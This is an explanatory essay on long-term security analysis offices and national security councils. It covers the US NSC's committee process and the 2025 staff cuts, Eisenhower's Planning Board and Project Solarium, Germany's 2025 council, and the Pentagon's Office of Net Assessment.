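# Government Offices for Long-Term Security Analysis and Their Relation to National Security Councils

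## What national security councils do, and where long-term analysis could sit

In a national security council, a head of government meets with senior ministers and officials to settle security policy that involves more than one department. The council's staff spend most of their time on current business such as wars, summits and sanctions. Governments have also created offices for long-term security analysis, which study threats and trends several years to several decades ahead to inform present decisions. This analysis has little effect unless people with the power to act on it read it, and in security policy those people meet in the council. The American National Security Council (NSC) is a well-documented example of such a council.

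### The council, the adviser and the staff

American presidents had no national security council until the 1940s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022), a briefing for members of Congress, the State, War and Navy departments first set up a standing liaison committee in 1938. It met irregularly and dealt mostly with Latin America. Committees multiplied during the Second World War, but many advised the president's advisers rather than the president. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Harry Truman believed that the country could have foreseen the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor if its departments had worked together.

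Congress created the NSC in the National Security Act of 1947, which also established the CIA and put the armed services under one secretary of defence. Most of the debate was about merging the services, and hardly anyone objected to the council.

The act as amended, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires the council to advise the president on integrating domestic, foreign and military policy, and to appraise the country's "objectives, commitments, and risks" against its actual and potential military power. The council's statutory members are the president, the vice president, the secretaries of state, defence, energy and the treasury, and, since 2022, the director of a White House pandemic office. The president may add others. Nothing in the act limits the council to present concerns. President Trump's January 2025 directive, the White House's *Organization of the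 National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), includes "long-term strategic planning" among the council's purposes, but creates no committee for it and assigns it to nobody by name.

The national security adviser runs the council's process and staff, sets the agenda, sees that the papers are ready and records what the president decides. The section of law that establishes the council does not mention the post. Congress provided for an executive secretary to head the staff, but the adviser's authority comes from the president, who makes the appointment without a Senate vote. Advisers do not routinely testify before Congress. An office for long-term analysis inside that staff would also work in private, which would make candour easier but would mean that few outsiders would notice if the office stopped working.

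Many of the staff are detailees, career officials whom the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies lend to the White House for one or two years. Julia Curlee was the NSC's acting senior director for intelligence programmes at the end of the Biden administration and in the first days of Trump's second term, and the White House dismissed her from the staff in April 2025. In *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026), she estimates that a newcomer needs 12 to 18 months to acquire the working knowledge the job demands. Many detailees must therefore leave at about the time they become good at the job, which is a poor arrangement for following a trend over a decade.

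### One decision on its way up

Suppose the Treasury wants to sanction the largest bank in a country that is helping a rival. The State Department is negotiating with that country, the Pentagon has a base there, and the CIA has spent years learning to follow payments through the bank. The example is invented, but Curlee warns that a sanctions package designed by the Treasury alone can ruin intelligence sources overnight.

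The proposal starts in an interagency policy committee, which the Trump administration calls a policy coordination committee. A member of the NSC staff chairs it, and officials of roughly assistant-secretary rank represent the departments. They write a paper with options: sanction the bank, sanction a few of its officers, wait for the talks to finish, or do nothing. At this stage, the CIA's representative can explain what the country stands to lose.

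The paper then goes to the Deputies Committee, which the deputy national security adviser chairs and which includes the second-in-command of each department concerned. The deputies check that the analysis is sound and the options are real. They can send a weak paper back down, and after a decision is made, they monitor whether departments carry it out.

The Principals Committee brings together the cabinet secretaries without the president, and the national security adviser chairs it. Under Trump's directive, the committee reaches agreement when every voting member present either backs the same option or formally abstains. If the principals agree and no voting member insists that the matter needs the president, they can settle it themselves. Otherwise it goes to the full NSC, where the president presides and decides.

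Few questions reach the full U.S. National Security Council. In most administrations it meets infrequently and at the end of a long deliberation, according to the American Foreign Service Association, which represents U.S. diplomats. Barack Obama held a series of full council meetings in 2011 before approving the raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

This hierarchy of committees is the interagency process, and its main purpose is coordination, which Curlee calls the function no other part of the US government can replicate. In the sanctions case, each department could give the president a good answer to its own question, but the answers would conflict. *The National Security Council's Decision-Making Process*, which the Federation of American Scientists wrote as Mike Waltz was becoming adviser, also finds the weakness in coordination. It argues that a department can in effect veto options that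 threaten its interests, so the president often sees only a consensus that leaves things as they are. Trump's directive partly addresses this by requiring the staff to develop their own options and report disagreements faithfully. But matters that the principals settle among themselves still never reach the president.

### Why distant risks lose out

These procedures allow the council to consider a risk that is 20 years away, but someone has to get it onto an agenda. Under Trump's directive, any voting member may propose an item, and the national security adviser decides whether to include it. A slow shift in a rival's industrial capacity is harder to get onto an agenda than a hostage crisis because it has no deadline and no cabinet secretaries asking for a meeting that afternoon.

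The Congressional Research Service reports that the NSC staff has offices for long-term strategic issues and working groups for emerging ones. It also reports that crises requiring a response from the whole government have become more frequent and involve the NSC more deeply. Because the staff is small, the people who could analyze issues decades ahead are also the ones available to write options papers for immediate decisions.

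In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill give a more general account of why governments neglect the future. Some of the causes are "epistemic", meaning they concern what officials know. Distant effects are hard to predict, and it is reasonable to give less weight to a benefit that may never arrive. Officials also make mistakes, such as responding more to vivid dangers than to abstract trends, overrating their ability to control a risk, and reusing whatever worked last time. John and MacAskill suggest that decision-makers facing the new coronavirus may have assumed it would behave like SARS or MERS, when they could have used its own rates of spread and fatality.

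Other causes are motivational. People prefer benefits sooner just because they are sooner, and they favour family and contemporaries over citizens not yet born. The remaining causes are institutional, and can stop even officials who know and care enough to plan ahead. Elections reward politicians for results that are visible before polling day. Estimates of what a law will cost usually stop within a decade, and round-the-clock news coverage puts officials under pressure to react instantly. A government also cannot firmly bind its successor, so voters and officials have good reason to doubt that a long programme will survive.

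John and MacAskill's account of politics in general fits the NSC staff imperfectly, because detailees do not stand for election. But the president does, and the staff work to the president's priorities. The account also bears on what a dedicated office could achieve. A dedicated office is a standing unit, with its own head and staff, whose main duty is long-term analysis or the preparation that follows from it. Its analysis can help an adviser who doesn't know about a long-term issue, but it can do much less about one who has read the analysis and has neither the time nor any reason to act on it.

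### The size of the staff and the cuts of 2025

Whether the staff can look beyond daily business depends partly on its size. The figures below count only policy staff and come from Curlee, except the earliest, which is from the Congressional Research Service.

| Administration | NSC policy staff |
|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush, early 1990s | about 50 |
| Clinton | about 100 |
| George W. Bush, after September 2001 | about 204 |
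| Obama, at the peak | 222 |
| Trump, late in the first term | about 119 |
| Biden, at the end | 186 |
| Trump, June 2025 | fewer than 50 |

Former defence secretaries Robert Gates and Leon Panetta accused Obama's NSC of micromanaging departments and going directly to military commanders. Congress responded by capping the NSC's professional staff at 200 in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2017. The cap covers employees, detailees and contractors but not support and administrative posts, and it took effect 18 months after the act became law in December 2016. Congress set no minimum, and according to Curlee, nobody had imagined a president who would want too few staff.

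On 22 January 2025, the third day of Trump's second term, the White House told 160 career detailees to leave. More dismissals followed on 2 April, after an outside activist gave the president a list of supposed enemies within the administration. On 1 May Trump removed Waltz as adviser. Marco Rubio became acting adviser while remaining secretary of state, and only Henry Kissinger had held both posts before. Later that month Axios reported in *Scoop* a plan to cut the total staff of about 350 by roughly half. By June, on Curlee's count, fewer than 50 policy experts remained. One senior director covered the whole Western Hemisphere without any working-level staff, and nobody covered Africa. Meanwhile, the homeland security adviser's office and the counterterrorism directorate grew, so the cuts followed the president's priorities and were not only meant to save money.

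Administration officials told Axios that the National Security Council staff was full of long-serving people who did not share the president's vision; one called it "the ultimate Deep State". They also said that having committees feed other committees slowed decisions, and that Trump's cabinet got on well enough not to need a mediator. For example, they said, when Trump announced an end to sanctions on Syria, the cabinet secretaries simply told their deputies to carry out the order. Robert O'Brien, an adviser from Trump's first term, and a co-author had already argued in American Global Strategies' *Now is the time to get the National Security Council right* (2025) that the staff had grown far beyond what the council's founders intended.

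Some people who shared the administration's suspicions thought shrinking the council was the wrong remedy. Former NSC employees said in *Inside Trump's Shake-Up of the National Security Council*, published by the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, that a weaker council could hand authority to hostile career officials in the departments. A former member similarly argued in CBS News' *Trump's National Security Council trimmed in restructuring, sources say* that the White House needed loyal people on the council rather than fewer people. Another was more critical of the council and cited Iraq and Afghanistan as its record.

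Curlee argues that departments follow their own preferences when nobody makes them coordinate, and that this narrows the president's choices without the president knowing. She writes that the principals still meet, but the assistant-secretary meetings that should prepare their options have never returned to their normal schedule. She blames this for failures in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The White House had no clear plan for Iran closing the Strait of Hormuz to oil shipments, and the State Department did not urge Americans to leave the region until two days after the first strikes, when the airspace had already closed.

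Curlee's argument about the suspended meetings is stronger than her argument about staff size. She says the NSC had not been so small since Eisenhower, but the elder Bush's staff was about the same size, and she credits his adviser, Brent Scowcroft, with building the modern committee system. On Iran, she reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned Trump about the strait before the strikes, and that Pentagon wargames had shown the danger for decades. So the long-term analysis existed and the president had heard its conclusion. A working Deputies Committee might have turned the warning into a plan for tankers and evacuation flights, but it is unclear whether it would have changed the decision to strike.

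The council recovered some of its standing during 2026, at least in its formal structure. In June a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (2026), described Rubio allies moving into senior posts, including Mike Needham as a deputy adviser, and suggested that the NSC might regain some of its former influence. By August the other deputy, Andy Baker, was leaving (Slattery, 2026, *White House national security official to depart administration*). In September Trump dropped "acting" from Rubio's title as national security adviser (Curtis, 2026, *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor*), and late in the year Rubio still held both that job and his post as secretary of state. On 25 November the White House announced that it would add experts and move its cyber teams under the NSC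 and the Homeland Security Council, a sister body for domestic threats that shares the NSC's staff (MeriTalk, *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*). Curlee's count of policy staff predates these changes.

Councils in parliamentary systems work differently. Britain's is a cabinet committee that David Cameron set up in 2010 without legislation. Its members are ministers who share responsibility for its decisions. Permanent civil servants do most of the staff work, so most of the staff can stay when the government changes.

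### Six questions and five places

Offices for long-term analysis vary a good deal, and six questions bring out the differences that affect whether they last and whether anyone listens.

1. What is the legal basis? A law, a presidential directive and a minister's decision are successively easier to undo. Even a law has limits, since an administration can leave a statutory office empty.
2. Where in government does the office sit? This largely settles whose problems its staff hear about and who writes their performance reviews.
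3. Who receives the work? The reader may be the president, the adviser, one cabinet secretary, the legislature or the public. Under Trump's directive only voting members may propose items for the NSC, so in that system an office needs at least one of them as an ally.
4. What subject does it cover, and how far ahead? One office may compare two militaries over 20 years while another prepares for a single kind of disaster that could come next winter.
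5. What does it produce? Possible products include a net assessment (a long-run comparison of one's own strengths and weaknesses with a rival's), a set of scenarios, a scan for early signs of trouble, or a plan that departments must follow.
6. What protects the staff and their findings? It matters who can dismiss the head, cut the budget, or rewrite a conclusion before it reaches its reader. The detailees of January 2025 had no protection worth the name.

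An office for long-term analysis could sit in several places. An office at arm's length from ministers, in an independent body or close to the legislature, has the most freedom to reach unwelcome conclusions but is also the easiest to ignore. John and MacAskill propose research institutes with roughly this kind of independence. An office in the intelligence service has access to secrets and a tradition of keeping analysis separate from policy, but that tradition discourages it from making recommendations. An office in a department can serve a single powerful reader for years, as the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment did with successive secretaries of defence, but its analysis will tend to reflect that department's view of the world.

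An office can also sit beside the council, in the Executive Office of the President (the group of units that serve the president directly) or in a prime minister's office. It then has its own head and budget and works near the people who make decisions, though it may have to compete with the council's staff over the same subjects. The remaining option is to put the analysts on the council staff itself. There they are closest to the adviser and to the papers that shape decisions, but they are also the most readily available for other work when a crisis breaks out. Dwight Eisenhower put his planners there in 1953, on the Planning Board.

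## Long-term planning inside the council: Eisenhower's Planning Board and later attempts

Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953 convinced that the country had no steady plan for the Cold War. Harry Truman had cut defence spending deeply after 1945, then raised it rapidly when North Korea invaded the South in 1950. *U.S. National Security Strategy* (Lettow, 2021) describes Eisenhower as exasperated by that swing. He wanted a policy the country could afford and sustain for decades. During the transition he asked Robert Cutler, a Boston banker who had worked on his campaign, to study how to make better use of the NSC, and chose him as special assistant for national security affairs, the post that later became national security adviser. Eisenhower approved Cutler's recommendations on 17 March.

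### The Planning Board and "policy hill"

Cutler did not build a large White House staff. Eisenhower, like Truman, wanted the departments to keep doing the staff work, according to American Foreign Relations' *National Security Council The truman and eisenhower years*. The Planning Board was made up of officials of about assistant-secretary rank, one chosen by each agency represented on the council and by the Treasury, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA. It replaced the Senior Staff, a similar group from Truman's time. Robert Bowie, the State Department's member for the first four years, also ran that department's policy planning staff.

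Cutler described the arrangement in the CIA's *Intelligence Foundation for Policy*. Each member had direct access to the head of his department and could draw on all its resources for research. When a member took a position in board discussions, he could therefore check whether his secretary would defend it in front of the president.

Officials called the process "policy hill", which ProQuest's *Dwight D. Eisenhower National Security Files, 1953–1961* describes as recommendation, decision and implementation. A paper on policy towards Iran, for example, began as a department's draft, often from State. The board argued over it, sometimes line by line and for several meetings. Where members could not agree, they printed the rival wordings side by side, and these "splits" went to the council with the rest of the text. Council members received the paper well before their meeting. Cutler introduced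 it and pointed out the splits, and the council then approved, changed or rejected the recommendations, usually with Eisenhower presiding. The president made the final decision and sent the policy to the departments that had to carry it out.

This work took a great deal of time. Cutler presided at 504 meetings of the board, more than two a week, over periods totaling almost four years. He also assisted Eisenhower at 179 meetings of the full council.

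Eisenhower set up the Operations Coordinating Board in September 1953. Its members were under secretaries, one rank above the members of the Planning Board. According to Cutler's account for the CIA, it helped the departments coordinate their plans for policies that the president had already approved. It could ask a department what it was doing about a policy and report back to the council, but it could not give a department orders.

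The Planning Board handled planning and the Operations Coordinating Board handled execution, but Eisenhower let their memberships overlap, and Cutler belonged to both. Cutler left in 1955 and returned in January 1957. According to the State Department editors' note to his *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, which summarises the letter reappointing him, Eisenhower wanted him to watch over the coordination and timing of policies involving several departments, and made him vice chairman of the Operations Coordinating Board.

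The Planning Board was only partly a dedicated office. It had a chairman and a small staff, but its members worked in their own departments between meetings. It also wrote policy more than it studied trends. The closest it came to long-term security analysis was the yearly review of Basic National Security Policy, the paper that set the general direction for the rest of national security policy.

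### Three teams in the summer of 1953

The first version of that paper under Eisenhower came out of Project Solarium. In May 1953 he discussed Soviet policy with a few advisers in the White House sunroom, or solarium, and agreed to have three teams each make the best possible case for a different strategy, as lawyers would. The teams worked in secret at the National War College in Washington for about six weeks.

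George Kennan led Team A. As a diplomat in Moscow in 1946, he had sent the "Long Telegram", which warned that Soviet leaders would keep trying to expand their influence but would back away from strong resistance. His team defended containment, which meant working with allies to resist Soviet expansion, avoiding a general war, and waiting for the Soviet system's own weaknesses to take effect. Team B, under Major General James McCormack, wanted Washington to draw a line around the communist bloc and announce that crossing it would mean general war with the United States. This would cost less because the country would rely on nuclear weapons for much of its deterrence and could keep fewer soldiers abroad. Team C, under Vice Admiral Richard Conolly, argued for "rollback", which meant using political, economic and covert pressure to pull territory out of the Soviet bloc, and accepted a higher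 risk of war.

The teams presented their cases to the council in an all-day session on 16 July. Eisenhower asked them to combine their best ideas. They objected that the strategies were incompatible, and the Planning Board took over the work of turning them into one policy. The draft it sent to the council in October left disagreements unresolved. The Treasury and the Budget Bureau wanted the paper to treat the economic strain of defence spending as a danger equal to the Soviet threat, but other departments thought this put the budget ahead of the country's safety.

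Eisenhower approved the resulting paper, NSC 162/2, on 30 October 1953. It kept containment as the aim and adopted Team B's heavy reliance on nuclear retaliation, which allowed Eisenhower to plan for smaller conventional forces. This policy became known as the New Look. The paper did not adopt Team C's programme of forcing back Soviet power, although covert pressure on the bloc continued.

It is hard to tell how much the exercise changed Eisenhower's mind. Lettow reports that he already shared Kennan's view of the Soviet threat and thought the Soviet Union overextended. But his party had campaigned in 1952 on liberating Eastern Europe, and during Solarium his cabinet had to listen to a detailed account of what that would involve. The teams, unlike the standing board, could argue freely because none of them had to protect a department's programme.

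### Jackson's inquiry and Kennedy's dismantling

By the late 1950s the most important critic of the machinery was Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State. In July 1959, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, Eisenhower approved guidelines for an aide's talks with Jackson about congressional hearings on the NSC. Jackson's subcommittee on national policy machinery took evidence in 1960 and 1961 and published a series of staff reports.

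The reports described a council that had become too formal and produced too much paper. The staff argued that because every department had a member on the Planning Board, its papers tended towards wording that everyone could sign, which gave little help to an official choosing between two courses of action. The staff found the Operations Coordinating Board weaker still, since it had no power of command and spent much of its time on routine reports. They recommended that the next president abolish it and use a smaller, less formal council. Jackson, a Democrat, was making this case in an election year, when his party was accusing Eisenhower of letting the country drift. He did not object to planning itself, and his subcommittee's volumes gave more than a hundred pages to how the Soviet Union and China made decisions and long-range plans.

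Eisenhower had made one of the same complaints privately. In his 1958 *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Cutler apologised to him for failing to bring out the issues, as distinct from the text that expressed them, as sharply as the president wanted. The Planning Board was then at its tenth meeting on that year's Basic Policy. Cutler nevertheless thought nothing at his level was more useful than this "great annual struggle", because the departments' strongest views clashed there while the president saw only the outcome. If Cutler was right, the benefit lay mainly in what the participants learned, and much of it would be lost when they left office.

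John F. Kennedy abolished the Operations Coordinating Board in February 1961. According to a 1996 State Department press release quoted in SourceWatch's *Operations Coordinating Board*, he also moved some of the Planning Board's functions to the State Department and brought the White House's foreign policy staff together under his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. That September, Bundy wrote to Jackson that the new staff had deliberately removed the distinction between planning and operations. Smith (1988), the NSC staff's own history of the Kennedy and Johnson years, describes how the staff came to work directly for the president under its special assistants. Presidents gained staff who did not answer to a department, but the same people now handled both daily cables and any long-term planning.

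The failed Bay of Pigs landing, which admirers of Eisenhower's system often cite, is weaker evidence for the Planning Board than it seems. In April 1961 a force of Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed there and surrendered within three days. A small circle had approved the plan in secret, and no standing board had tested its assumptions. But the operation began under Eisenhower in 1960, and his administration also kept covert operations away from the board. Cutler mentions a separate small group that considered "special operations".

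Opinion of the board has risen since Jackson's day. Fred Greenstein, a political scientist, and Richard Immerman, a historian, argued in 2000 that Eisenhower's arrangements had worked well and that his successors had discarded them because of a mistaken view of how they worked. In *Getting Serious about Strategic Planning*, a memorandum addressed to Barack Obama, Lettow and Mahnken (2009) called the Eisenhower years the generally accepted "gold standard" for planning. Others have been less enthusiastic, including the historian Anna Kasten Nelson, who noted in 1983 that Eisenhower settled much in small meetings in his office, away from the council.

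Both accounts can be true. The board's discussions gave senior officials a shared understanding of the president's aims, and Eisenhower could then make quick decisions with a few of them. The record gives less support to the idea that the board foresaw much in its papers. It used them to revise an agreed strategy each year, and departments had good reason to defend the assumptions behind their budgets.

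### Bush's committee and Obama's foresight process

No later president rebuilt the two boards. Richard Nixon's NSC staff briefly housed a net assessment group, which moved to the Pentagon in 1973. Ronald Reagan's staff ran a planning effort from early 1982 without creating a permanent body. Groups of assistant secretaries drafted most of the papers, the council debated them, and Reagan edited many himself. They produced an overall strategy first, then based directives for particular regions and subjects on it. Lettow and Mahnken consider this planning effort as successful as Eisenhower's. It suggests that an attentive president can get long-range planning done through the ordinary committees.

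In 2005 George W. Bush's administration created a small strategic planning directorate on the NSC staff, under the national security adviser Stephen Hadley. It was meant to advise Hadley and the president as a policy planning office advises a cabinet secretary. On 28 August 2008 a presidential directive, NSPD-60, set up the National Security Policy Planning Committee, which reported to the NSC or the Principals Committee. Its members were the heads of the planning offices in the security departments and agencies. Some were political appointees and others were career officials.

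Bush directed the committee to coordinate the writing of the National Security Strategy and similar documents, recommend medium- and long-term policies, question existing policy and offer alternatives, and plan for events that would do great damage. Questioning existing policy is the most interesting of these tasks because the committee's members came from the departments whose work it would criticise.

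The committee had little time to show results because Bush left office less than five months after signing the directive. It met its counterparts from foreign governments, and the administration had started to plan systematically for unlikely but serious contingencies. Lettow and Mahnken, who both worked on planning under Bush, urged Obama to keep the committee but described the NSC's planning office as short-staffed and "not yet on sure footing". They wrote that senior officials responsible for a region often lacked the time or the habits that joint long-term planning requires.

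Obama's staff kept a committee for strategic planning and added a "foresight process" in which the departments' deputies were to study long-term trends while Washington held fewer meetings overall. Will Grenoble, a US Navy commander, describes the process in the Belfer Center's *Breaking the Tyranny of Crisis in National Security Planning* (2024). He considers it a step beyond Bush's committee but names no decision that came from it. He writes that crises distracted the senior leaders and drew key staff away to other work.

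The choice of deputies helps to explain this. A deputy secretary can commit a department to a course of action, which the head of a planning office usually cannot, so foresight among deputies had a better chance of leading to action. But the Deputies Committee also manages crises. In 2014 alone its members dealt with Russia's seizure of Crimea, the advance of Islamic State in Iraq and the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Bush's committee of professional planners had more time for distant problems but less power to act on them.

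### Germany's council of 2025

Germany has tried to build foresight into a council from the start. Earlier governments had debated creating a national security council but failed to agree on one. Friedrich Merz campaigned for one in early 2025, and in August his cabinet adopted its rules of procedure. The chancellor chairs the council, a cabinet committee with nine other ministers as members. It absorbed an older committee that had dealt mainly with arms exports.

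The rules of procedure for Germany's National Security Council, the Bundesregierung's *Geschäftsordnung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates* (2026), took effect on 28 August 2025. They make the council responsible for strategy development and strategic foresight, as well as coordination, a shared assessment of the situation and arms export control. The Bundesregierung's founding summary, *Kernelemente der Geschäftsordnung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates (NSR)* (2025), adds that the council is to identify medium-term and long-term threats, prepare for them, develop options and update the National Security Strategy, with help from think tanks and academics.

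A staff unit in the Chancellery, the head of government's office, does this work. The unit has three sections: one assembles a common picture of the current situation, one handles "Strategic Foresight and Planning", and the third is the secretariat. Together they have 13 posts, plus any liaison officers the ministries send. If the posts were split evenly, about four people would work on foresight.

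On paper those people are well placed. Under the rules, the head of the staff unit, who supervises the foresight section, proposes what the council should discuss and in what order, and the chancellor sets the agenda. Bush's planners never had that advantage. But the head of the unit also has other duties. The chancellor's chief of staff ran it at first, and in January 2026 it passed to his foreign policy adviser, who already heads the Chancellery's foreign policy department.

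In *Der „Faktor Mensch“ im Nationalen Sicherheitsrat*, an assessment of the German council's first months, Meyer and Neumann (2026) fear that leading it will become an afterthought for people with such demanding day jobs. They also judge its 13 posts far too few to produce an integrated assessment and organise cooperation among the ministries. Britain's council secretariat, by comparison, has at times had up to 200 people, and the EU's two intelligence analysis centres have about 80 and 40 analysts. When the council was new, *How Germany’s New National Security Council Can Succeed* (2025), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, concluded more mildly from the same number that the council would be a hub and not a command centre. German politics will probably allow no more than that, since the constitution makes each minister responsible for his or her own ministry.

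Afghanistan makes the strongest case for such a hub. According to Meyer and Neumann, a parliamentary inquiry found that a scenario in which the Taliban returned to power did not reach the chancellor's level before 13 August 2021, two days before Kabul fell. The president of the foreign intelligence service testified that he had not spoken with Angela Merkel during the 18 months under investigation. German analysts had foreseen the outcome, but the government lacked a route for their warning. Meyer and Neumann recommend a full-time national security adviser and a warning officer responsible for carrying such messages upwards. They also want the government to settle officials' next postings before those officials join the staff, because someone who expects to return to a ministry may soften a judgement that the ministry dislikes.

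The council has dealt mostly with current problems. At its first meeting, in November 2025, it adopted an action plan against sabotage, disinformation and other "hybrid" threats, mainly from Russia (dpa, *Measures to counter hybrid threats*, 2025). In June 2026 it ordered a review of Germany's emergency-supply laws and planned an institute for AI security (*Nationaler Sicherheitsrat will KI-Sicherheitsinstitut gründen*, 2026). In September it discussed a drone incident from the month before and agreed on faster reform of investment screening and on steps to secure raw materials (dts Nachrichtenagentur, *Nationaler Sicherheitsrat berät erneut zu Drohnenvorfall in Leipzig*, 2026). On 3 November ministers discussed NATO's defence plans, security in space and riots from the previous weekend (dts Nachrichtenagentur, *Nationaler Sicherheitsrat berät über Nato-Verteidigungsplanungen*, 2026).

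Supply chains and space are long-term subjects, so the council does more than respond to incidents. But the government's accounts of the September and November sessions mention neither a foresight study nor a new edition of the National Security Strategy. The chair can classify papers up to the highest level, so some foresight work may have stayed secret. After a year, politicians from Merz's party and the opposition Greens wanted a stronger council and were open to a national security adviser. One of them, the Christian Democrat Roderich Kiesewetter, called the council a paper tiger in *CDU und Grüne fordern Stärkung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrats* (2026).

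Parliament may become a second audience for the foresight section's work. A Bundestag subcommittee whose remit includes strategic foresight now follows the council, and on 5 October 2026 it held a public session on a national risk analysis (Deutscher Bundestag, *Fachgespräch zur „Nationalen Risikoanalyse“*, 2026). Its members can ask what the section has written, a question that American planners on the NSC staff have rarely had to answer in public.

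### Grenoble's proposal

Grenoble proposes a general remedy for what happened to Obama's process. The NSC would divide some committees by time horizon without adding staff, and Congress would require long-range reports so that the next president could not simply drop the work.

The NSC's interagency policy committees now each handle strategy, planning and daily business for one region or subject. Grenoble proposes that they keep current policy and crises, while new standing committees take over strategy, long-term and contingency planning, and checking whether policies worked. He borrows the idea from military staffs, where a strategy team passes its work to planners, who pass it to an operations team, and another cell measures the results. The deputies, the principals and the president would review the new committees' work at fixed intervals.

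Eisenhower's boards are Grenoble's main precedent, and they partly support him. The Planning Board met hundreds of times over eight years, and its members kept time for planning through the Suez crisis, the Soviet invasion of Hungary and the launch of Sputnik. But Grenoble overstates the resemblance when he describes the Operations Coordinating Board as responsible for immediate crises. It followed up decisions that the council had already made, and Eisenhower handled many emergencies in his office with a few advisers. Jackson's complaint about vague papers is also a complaint about planners who are too far from operations. Eisenhower addressed this problem by having Cutler sit on both boards. Grenoble's proposal contains little to prevent it from recurring, apart from the committee that checks results.

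Bush and Obama also had committees for long-term planning, but these did not keep their members on that work. A separate committee does not protect planners' time if they are also on call for emergencies, so the most important part of Grenoble's plan is his insistence on strictly separating the planners from the staff who handle crises. He admits that the plan's success would depend entirely on the adviser's influence and the president's willingness to take part. Reagan's experience indicates that the new committees might be unnecessary under a president who attended as faithfully as Eisenhower. If the president stayed away, officials would soon send their assistants instead.

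Grenoble would free up staff by merging regional and subject committees, and would have the Pentagon lend strategists to teach planning to other departments such as the Treasury and Commerce. This would keep the NSC staff small, which fits the practice of the 1950s, when the departments did most of the drafting. Relying on the Pentagon for teachers is riskier. Lettow and Mahnken also rate its planners as the government's most capable, but found that they naturally concentrate on the military side of policy and neglect the rest. Grenoble was writing about a staff of 50 to 100 permanent employees and up to 300 temporary ones. The cuts of 2025 left far fewer people to reassign, and the four or so Germans who work on foresight show how small a partitioned team can become.

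Grenoble suggests that Congress require by law a 50-year outlook on national power, a 20-year prospectus for defence and intelligence spending, or a set of government-wide contingency plans. He points out that a statute has similarly required the president to send Congress a National Security Strategy every year since 1986, which has obliged successive advisers to devote staff time to one.

Presidents have followed the statute loosely. According to Lettow, those since George W. Bush have produced one strategy per four-year term, which he thinks sensible, and most of the public documents since the Cold War had little connection with rigorous planning. He calls the requirement "at best, a mixed blessing" and describes the typical product as a cross between a speech and a box-ticking exercise. He thinks Cold War strategies were better because officials wrote them in secret as instructions to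 the departments. A 50-year outlook written for Congress would risk the same problems as the annual strategy, since no official would have to act on it.

The contingency plans are more promising. A plan for the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, for instance, would have to name the departments responsible for finding tankers and flying Americans out. A congressional committee with the right clearances could then ask each department whether it had rehearsed its part.

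## The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

The Office of Net Assessment in the Defense Department succeeded a net assessment group on Richard Nixon's NSC staff that had lasted about two years. The office operated for more than 51 years, comparing American strengths and weaknesses with those of rivals and usually looking 20 to 30 years ahead. It had about a dozen staff and only two permanent directors. The first, Andrew Marshall, held the job from 1973 until 2015.

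### From the White House to the Pentagon

Marshall was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that began as an Air Force project. He saw the Cold War as a long competition between large organisations whose habits and budgets changed slowly. Someone who understood Soviet habits could choose moves that cost the Soviet Union more than they cost the United States. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, first hired Marshall to review the quality of the intelligence reaching the president. As part of his November 1971 reorganisation of the intelligence agencies, Nixon created a Net Assessment Group on the NSC staff under Marshall.

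Officials who wanted an honest comparison of American and Soviet forces, the group's subject, had no obvious source for one. The CIA studied Soviet forces but generally avoided judging American ones. The armed services knew American forces well, but they had budgets to defend and so had a reason to make the Soviet Union look formidable.

The NSC staff proved an awkward place for this work. Marshall had few people and needed data on American forces that only the Pentagon held. Kissinger was busy with the Vietnam War and with negotiations in Moscow and Beijing. In July 1973 James Schlesinger, whom Marshall knew well from RAND, became secretary of defence and wanted the comparisons for himself. Andrew Krepinevich, who later served on Marshall's staff, writes in CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025) that Kissinger and Schlesinger agreed to put an office in the Pentagon. The office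 would give the secretary independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, including where each side had the advantage and what problems lay ahead.

Marshall became director on 16 November 1973. War in the Middle East took up much of Kissinger's time that autumn, and an analyst on the NSC staff would have struggled to interest anyone in long-term analysis. Schlesinger was just as busy, but he had thousands of other people to call on in an emergency.

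### A dozen people and one reader

Directive 5111.11, an internal order that the Pentagon reissued several times, set out the office's mandate. One version, the Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment* (2009), defines net assessment broadly, as a comparison of the military, technological, political and economic factors behind the relative strength of nations. Its purpose is to find problems and opportunities that senior defence officials should know about. An assessment could cover a whole region or a single type of weapon. The director also had to maintain a library of old intelligence and data on American forces, which is needed to measure trends.

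Two provisions made the director unusually independent. He reported directly to the secretary and deputy secretary, and he could produce analyses of policy and strategy that nobody had requested if he judged them necessary. Krepinevich writes in the CNAS essay that the office sent its findings straight to the Pentagon's leaders so that the bureaucracy could not block or dilute them. On Eisenhower's Planning Board, by contrast, every department argued over a paper's wording before the president saw it. Marshall told his staff to be "relentlessly skeptical" of conventional wisdom and said that they were there "to inform, not to please".

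The directive gave the director little power over anyone else. He could request reports from the rest of the department and issue instructions about net assessment, but he could not, for example, make the Navy buy a different ship. He had to coordinate any letters to Congress with the department's legislative and budget officials.

He also had a formal role at the NSC, representing the secretary whenever the council developed a national net assessment. The council did not always rely on him, and in 1977 Jimmy Carter's NSC staff ran a large comparison of American and Soviet power under Samuel Huntington, a political scientist the White House had brought in for the purpose. Most of the office's work was for the secretary, who sits on the council and could raise a finding there if he found it persuasive.

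The office cost little by the Pentagon's standards. *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, gives a figure of $10 million to $20 million a year, out of a defence budget of about $850 billion. A staff of a dozen could not do that much research themselves, so much of the money went to think tanks, universities and consultants. The office also ran thousands of war games over the decades, often with the armed services or outside institutes.

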